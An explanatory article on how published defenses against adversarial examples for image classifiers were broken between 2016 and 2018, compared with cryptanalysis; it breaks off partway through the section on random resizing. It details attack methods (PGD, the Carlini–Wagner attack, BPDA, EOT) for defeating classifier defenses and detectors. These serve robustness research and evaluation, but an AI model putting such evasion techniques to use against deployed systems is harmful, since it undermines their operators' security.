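# Public breaking of published defenses against adversarial examples, compared with cryptanalysis

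## Adversarial examples, defenses and what counts as a break

Cryptographers come to trust a cipher after outsiders have had its full design for years and failed to break it. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of machine-learning researchers put defenses against adversarial examples through a similar test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A defense is a published method meant to keep a model accurate on such inputs or to detect them. The group attacked defenses that had passed peer review at leading conferences, each under the rules stated in its own paper, and showed that most did not work.

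### Changing a photograph

Much of this research used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and 10,000 of the photographs are reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A computer stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue), so a photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. An image classifier takes that list, computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

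Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, and they found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Changes less than one-fifteenth the size, chosen against a particular classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

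Under the usual definition, a changed image x′ is an adversarial example for an original image x with true class y if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the classifier's answer on x′ differs from y. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest shift in any single value. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which lets an attacker use the budget on a few large changes or many small ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular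 wrong class.

The budget is a proxy for whether a change leaves the true class the same, and it works only if it is small. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy under a budget of 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this cannot be right, because an attacker who may shift every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform gray.

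The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say which experiment would prove the defense wrong. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defense, while a black-box attacker sees little more than the model's answers. A defense is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

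### Gradients, and how an attacker uses them

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the network's error on an image x with true class y. It is a single number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The slope for a weight is the change in the loss divided by the change in that weight, when the weight alone changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, and a standard procedure called backpropagation computes it in one sweep back through the network. Training repeatedly uses the gradient, on many images, to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

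An attacker uses backpropagation, as training does, but changes the pixel values instead of the weights. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and the attacker moves the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Let it tell cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding up the results, with a positive score meaning "cat". The slope of the score with respect to each input is simply that input's weight. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255, and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way, and together they lower it by

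3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A photograph that scored +0.9 for "cat" now scores about −0.06 and is classified as "dog", though no pixel value has changed by more than about 3%. This calculation ignores pixel values too close to black or white to move the full distance. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02.

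Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For n inputs with average absolute weight m, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

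Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to such attacks because they too behave almost linearly near a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported tests in which the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts this assumption. The sum above therefore illustrates well how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

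It also suggests a quick attack on any network, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method: compute the gradient once and move every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its slope. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so a single big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

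xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is up or down. The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any value more than ε away from the original image back to the edge of the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful attackers repeat it from several.

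### Training against the attack

If PGD can find a model's mistakes, a defender can train on them. This is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tried with their one-step method and which Mądry and colleagues put in the form of a contest:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that training with T attack steps per batch takes T + 1 times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues used seven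 steps on CIFAR-10, so their training took about eight times as much.

With a budget of 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. They called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

If the bracketed maximum is small for an image, it guarantees that no permitted change to that image can do much harm. But PGD, which searches for the maximum, may not reach it. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it comes close. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They likened this restriction on the attacker to the one in modern cryptography, which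 offers security only against attackers with limited computing time. They also released their code and challenged other researchers to attack the trained models.

### Rules taken from cryptography

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which says that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of the key alone and designers should treat everything else as public. The key is a short secret that sender and receiver share. If it leaks, they can replace it easily, unlike the design of a whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the same rule as "the enemy knows the system". The rule tells designers to work as if the opponent already had the method, but it does not oblige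 anyone to publish, as Petitcolas notes elsewhere.

A white-box evaluation applies a stricter form of this rule to classifiers. The attacker gets the trained weights as well as the design, so most defenses have nothing left that could serve as a key. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested a set of defenses and withheld from the attacker only the random numbers that some of them draw afresh for each input. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output fails their test, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

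Some researchers think the white-box attacker is too powerful to be worth worrying about. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that an attacker who can read a model's weights and alter its input images might as well alter its output directly. They would prefer work on physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs. Their objection is fair for many deployed systems. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that small-budget threat models match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. They also have reasons to study worst cases that don't involve attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone deliberately looking for it may find it quickly.

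Cryptographers also learned to distrust a designer's opinion of the design. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that anyone, amateur or expert, can create an algorithm that they themselves cannot break, and that it is a mistake to offer this as evidence of its strength. Charles Babbage made much the same complaint about amateur cipher-makers in 1864. A designer's own repairs may also add little security. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on inventing a cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, the client fixed it, and the firm broke the new version in two days. Researchers who propose defenses against adversarial examples face the same temptation to treat their own failure to break a defense as evidence of its strength. They also face a further difficulty,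 because an attack may fail either because the defense is sound or because the attack code contains a mistake, and the two cases look identical.

The last borrowed idea is the meaning of "break". Schneier explains in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* that academic cryptographers require much less of a break than laymen, who take it to mean reading other people's messages. If trying every key would take 2¹²⁸ encryptions, a method that takes 2¹¹⁰ is a break. It is about 262,000 times faster and still far too slow to use, but it shows that the cipher is weaker than its designers said.

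The same standard applies to a defense. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the white-box setting, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attack that reduces accuracy to 20% within that budget is a break, even if no one would ever use it in practice. An attack that needs 16/255 is not, because the reported result does not cover that budget. Carlini and colleagues insist that results outside the stated threat model can be useful research but do not refute the defense. A break does not have to reduce accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and they acknowledged that some of the underlying techniques might still have merit if tested properly.

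### One success against many failures

Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A defender cannot check every possible alteration. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single picture. Researchers therefore search with the attacks they have, and the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. For example, the same CIFAR-10 model, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

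The gap can be much wider than that. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step adversarial examples, which reduced its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks the same way with large budgets, PGD defeated them completely because they had adapted to one narrow kind of attack.

A defense can also make attacks fail by spoiling the gradients they depend on, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way will succeed. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking results from the defense's design. Because of gradient masking, Carlini and colleagues consider ready-made attacks, which were tuned against other models, weak tests of a defense. They ask for adaptive attacks, designed after the defense is fully specified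 and with knowledge of how it works. Even a failed adaptive attack is only as strong as evidence as the skill and effort put into it. A mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, and some defenses come with one, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only a particular set of test images and don't extend to new ones.

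## 2016 to 2017: the first published defenses are broken

Around 2016, two kinds of low-overhead defense against adversarial examples looked promising. One changed how a network was trained but not its design. The other added a detector to an ordinary classifier to reject suspicious inputs. Between July 2016 and November 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, broke leading examples of both.

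### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score for class i, the probability of that class is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The constant T is the temperature. Classifiers normally use T = 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Researchers already used high temperatures in distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one.

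In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept the procedure but made both networks the same size. They trained the first network at a high temperature, up to 100, and recorded its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". They trained a second network at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities instead of the bare labels, and set the temperature back to 1 for use. They expected the softer labels to keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that its answers would vary less around each image. They also showed that, for fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels, and supposed that the weights would keep this lower sensitivity once the temperature returned to 1.

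Their tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack made large changes to at most 112 input values per image, trying to get the image classified as a particular wrong class. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

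The argument's weak point was its assumption that the scores are fixed. During training, a network can cancel the division by T by producing scores about T times larger, and distilled networks do this. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten scores summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, these larger scores are no longer scaled down.

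Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 5 points in an ordinary network. The runner-up then gets a probability of roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In the distilled network the lead is about 500 points, and the probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers used in these computations cannot represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient shrinks with these probabilities and usually rounds to zero too, and the attacker then can't use it to work out how to change the input. This saturation produced the tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues had read as a sign of a smoother model.

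### Attacking the scores instead of the probabilities

The first break needed only a small repair to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the scores by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, with T = 100, the repaired attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, well under the limit of 112. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it showed no sign that distillation had added security.

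A month later they published a more general method, now known as the Carlini–Wagner attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Unlike PGD, which works within a fixed budget, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. To have an image x classified as t, its ℓ2 version searches for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ , −κ )

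Here Z gives the scores before the softmax. The first term keeps the change small. The second term measures how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the target class, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trial and error.

Because the formula uses scores, saturation in the softmax no longer matters. Carlini and Wagner chose its second term from seven candidates, the worst of which needed changes about three times as large as the best. The standard training loss, which earlier attacks had used, did badly even on ordinary networks. Its slope was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end.

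The attack succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This success rate means little without the distances, because the attack has no upper limit on how much it can change an image. With a random target class, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 1.76 for ordinary networks and 2.2 for distilled ones. On CIFAR-10 it rose by about 80%, from 0.33 to 0.60, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 values shifts each by only about 1% of the brightness range. The distillation temperature did not matter either, as its correlation with the distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100.

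Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the defended network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made against one network also works against another. They set κ to 40 to make examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and the distilled network misclassified them too. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), accordingly describes distillation as an example of gradient masking and notes that Papernot's group extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they divided the scores by T.

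### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers. Three trained a neural network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Two used statistical tests to check whether inputs were distributed like natural images. Of the last two, one blurred the image and the other switched off random parts of the network, in the hope that an adversarial example would then stop fooling the network.

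They tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and runs a strong attack on the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's weights, which is the white-box setting. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how its designers trained it, but has neither the weights nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy, attacks it and hopes the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original. Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker.

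One of the six was a detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, a small network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against their own attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. These last two figures may somewhat understate how well the design can work, since Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train and reported the best version they could produce.

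The white-box attack on the detector was more damaging. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which scored highest whenever the detector flagged an input. They then ran their usual attack on the combined classifier, targeting one of the ten ordinary classes, so any successful attack also evaded the detector. The average distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals.

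Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed a detector based on their finding that adversarial images used the last principal components far more than natural images did. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the border, which largely make up the last components. MNIST digits are centered, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero, but attacks tend to change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the difference disappeared. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the later components unchanged.

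The strongest of the ten detectors came from Reuben Feinman and colleagues. It runs an image through the network many times, with different parts switched off at random, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. On MNIST it caught 96% of examples from simple attacks with under 1% false alarms. Against the zero-knowledge Carlini–Wagner attack it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the examples made with the merged-classifier trick, and would have looked fairly secure if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. They traced the trick's failure to the detector's use of probabilities, which left their formula without a workable value of c, as in the earlier comparison. They then searched for a single image that would fool many copies of the network at once, each with different parts switched off at random. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. It needed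 an average distance of 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05 and close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 the distance grew about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still imperceptible.

Some of the other defenses failed for simpler reasons. Blurring an image is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, and when the attack included that layer, blurring did not increase the distance between the original and adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues had also proposed flagging images whose internal features were unlikely for their class, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals.

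Five of the ten detectors added nothing against a white-box attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property separating adversarial examples from natural images. They considered neural-network detectors the least effective and randomness the most promising direction. They advised designers to use strong iterative attacks, to show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails, to report false alarms along with detections, and to test on more than MNIST. They also advised designers to release their code, since they had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors whose designers did not release it, even when asked.

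### Combined defenses and secret ones

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining detectors that each stop some attacks would stop most attacks. One of the three combinations they tested was feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers on the input image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the input if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST against simple attacks, but He, Wei and colleagues evaded it for every image they tried. Evading the combination on MNIST required an average distance of 4.76 from the original image, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone.

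Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors from the group of ten, including Metzen's and the one based on unlikely features, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The distance an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the change to the image was still invisible. They suggested that transfer between detectors made the attack easier, though their data support this only in part. Examples made to evade either neural-network detector also evaded the unlikely-features detector over 90% of the time, but examples made to evade the unlikely-features detector evaded the neural-network detectors only about 20% of the time.

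Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, relied on secrecy instead. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. It rejects inputs that an autoencoder reproduces badly and passes the reproduced versions of the rest to the classifier. Meng and Chen found that a white-box attacker could defeat it completely, and they argued that nobody knew how to build a classifier that could withstand such an attacker. They therefore claimed security only in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows everything except the defense's weights. They trained several different autoencoders and picked one at random, an idea they took from the random keys used in cryptography. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0% in the white-box setting and 80% in the grey-box setting.

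Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted those rules. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, made images that fooled all of them, and sent the images to a separately trained MagNet. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The analogy with a key failed because autoencoders trained for the same task are similar enough that an attack on one set works on another, whereas an attacker who guesses a wrong key for a good cipher learns nothing about the real one.

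### What the designers had and had not tested

Designers had tested most of these defenses only on adversarial examples made without taking the defense into account. Tramèr and colleagues later estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks in 2017 was "close to zero". Papernot and colleagues argued, without testing it, that even an attacker who knew about the distillation had no clear way to exploit it, and they concluded that their defense would not start an arms race. This is the mistake that Schneier's law describes, and someone else found a way to exploit the distillation about eight months later.

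The designers could fairly answer that there was no agreed rule to break. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues used an attack with a reported success rate of 97% against undefended MNIST networks. They tested on two datasets and acknowledged that other attacks might still work. The Carlini–Wagner attack did not exist yet. The detectors' designers had a weaker excuse, since at least five of their seven papers appeared in 2017, months after that attack and its code became public.

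Some could also object that Carlini and Wagner tested claims the defenders had never made. No one had claimed that two of the neural-network detectors worked on CIFAR-10, so their poor results there do not count as breaks, although the white-box attacks on MNIST do. Xin Li and Fuxin Li had evaluated their detector on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, but Carlini and Wagner tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner cited other work showing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. It is reasonable to infer from this that the detector would fail on ImageNet, but they did not test it there.

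Researchers had no agreed standard for how much larger a defense had to make an attacker's perturbations to count as a success. Many of the defense papers named no perturbation budget, so a designer could present any increase as progress and an attacker could dismiss it as too small to see. For example, Carlini and Wagner evaded Feinman's randomized detector 98% of the time, yet they called it the only one of the ten defenses they tested that was not completely broken.

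## 2018: attacks on nine defenses accepted at one conference

By the end of 2017, many designers were testing their defenses against strong iterative attacks such as PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and several new defenses seemed to withstand them. In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that most of these defenses had only made the gradient unusable for the attacks, and that the adversarial examples still existed. They chose the defenses from papers accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, about three months before it took place.

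### Which papers, and under whose rules

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at the conference and attacked the nine that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Because they attacked every eligible paper, nobody could accuse them of picking weak targets. The other four either came with a proof or did not claim white-box security. An attack cannot refute a correct proof, and a white-box attack would not contradict the claims of a purely black-box defense.

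They tested each defense under its own threat model and on its designers' own datasets, since a failure elsewhere would not have refuted the paper. If a defense was recommended only for MNIST, they attacked it on MNIST. If a paper claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked only on the harder one. On ImageNet they chose to run targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones, on 1,000 random images. An untargeted attack can succeed by making a classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which is not an interesting failure.

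The designers had taken evaluation seriously. Athalye and colleagues estimated that it took up about half of most of the papers. Four of the nine defenses came with complete source code, and the attackers rebuilt the others. They first reproduced the reported results using the designers' own attacks, and they shared their findings with the designers.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Seven of the nine defenses turned out to rely on obfuscated gradients, which took three forms. Athalye and colleagues had a technique for each.

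**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. They arise when a defense includes an operation that has no useful slope, such as rounding, or when the arithmetic is numerically unstable. Many such defenses have the form f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a preprocessing step that is supposed to remove the attacker's changes. To be useful, g must leave normal images almost as they were, so g(x) ≈ x. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) exploits this. The attacker runs the real defense forward to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if g had done nothing:

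∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

For example, suppose a defense rounds its input, a single number x, down to the nearest 0.1. The classifier's score is the rounded value minus 0.45, and a positive score means "cat". At x = 0.52, the defense rounds to 0.5 and the score is +0.05. A tiny change to x does not change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. BPDA computes the gradient as if the rounding were the identity function, whose slope is 1, so the attacker lowers x to lower the score. Lowering x by 0.031 gives 0.489, which the defense rounds to 0.4. The score becomes −0.05, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

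The attacker must keep the real rounding in the forward direction. Without it, the score at 0.489 would be 0.489 − 0.45 = +0.039, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the step had failed. In practice, Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g in both directions worked much less well or not at all against two of the nine defenses. BPDA also fails when no adversarial example exists within the allowed distance. At x = 0.58, for example, every input within 0.031 rounds to 0.5 or 0.6, so the score stays positive.

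If g(x) is not close to x, the attacker can choose any smooth function h that approximates g and compute the gradient through h instead. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is usually good enough.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one set of random choices may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and others had introduced in 2017, attacks the average behaviour instead. If t is a random transformation of the input, then

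∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where E stands for the average over all possible transformations and t₁ to tₖ are k random samples. The attacker draws new samples at every step. Averaging k independent gradients shrinks their random part by a factor of √k, so ten samples cut it to about a third. The attacker needs to know only how the defense makes its random choices, not which ones it will make.

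**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs many rounds of computation before it classifies an image. Backpropagation multiplies slopes from one round to the next, so over many rounds the result can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable. If g is the defense's long computation, the attacker looks for a smooth function h such that

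g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

and then searches over z, using the gradient of f(h(z)). Suppose, for example, that g moves any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. Points of the form (cos z, sin z) are already on the circle, so g leaves them alone. The attacker can vary the angle z and never has to differentiate g.

### What was left of the nine

The table compares what the designers reported with the accuracy that remained under attack. Unless noted otherwise, attacks were limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.031, or about 8/255. Thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend could also be combined with adversarial training, but the figures here are for those defenses without it.

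| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Designers' result | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags inputs by their distances to normal images | CIFAR-10 | Every adaptive attack failed | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 1% or less (ℓ2) |
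| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 51% at 4/255 | 0%, corrected in 2020 to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can make | MNIST | Over 95% for the strongest model | 55% (ℓ2) |
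| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | About 15% at 0.015 | 15% at 0.015 |

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the reported accuracy of the last two. The first, the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, showed no sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found adversarial training hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes gained little protection against changes measured by other norms.

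The claim that Taesik Na and colleagues made for cascade adversarial training held up because it was modest. They had tested the defense with the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported the low accuracy they found. At the same perturbation budget of 0.015, the method of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70% accuracy.

PixelDefend is a typical case of a designer ruling out an attack too early. It uses a model of which pixel patterns are common in natural images to adjust an input, pixel by pixel, towards a more probable image nearby. Yang Song and colleagues dismissed attacks on the whole system because its long computation would make gradients vanish and attacks computationally demanding. BPDA avoided both problems by treating the adjustment as the identity function when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues ran this attack on only 500 images because of the computation required, and they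 used a closely related probability model with available trained weights. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 9% is large enough that neither shortcut is likely to matter. PixelDefend also added no robustness when they put it in front of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and colleagues started from the theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and designed an input format to break this linearity. A thermometer encoding with l levels replaces a pixel value x with l digits, where digit k is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) reported that the method improved accuracy on adversarial examples for four datasets without reducing it on ordinary images.

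Because the digits jump between 0 and 1, PGD cannot be applied directly to the pixels, so Buckman and colleagues wrote an attack that searched over the encoded digits. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against this attack. Adversarial training with seven steps of the attack raised accuracy to 80%. Mądry and colleagues had reached only about 46% with adversarial training on ordinary pixels, so this looked like a large advance.

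The designers' own results suggested that something was wrong. When they tested the thermometer network on adversarial examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell to 67%, lower than under attacks that used the thermometer network's own weights.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth stand-in for each digit:

h(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, this function has slope 1 for the first six digits and slope 0 for the last four, so the attacker can tell which way to change the pixel. Without adversarial training, the defended network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation the designers allowed and to 0% at the full amount, no better than an undefended network's.

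For the version with adversarial training, the attackers first confirmed the 80% figure using the designers' attack. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30% (20% in an early version of the attackers' paper). This is lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieves without any encoding. Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, and the encoding probably weakened the one used in training, so the network learned to resist only that weakened attack. Networks trained on one-step examples had failed against PGD for the same reason.

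### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defense that needed no retraining. It enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 black frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The researchers expected the changes made by an iterative attack to fit one combination so closely that they would fail on another.

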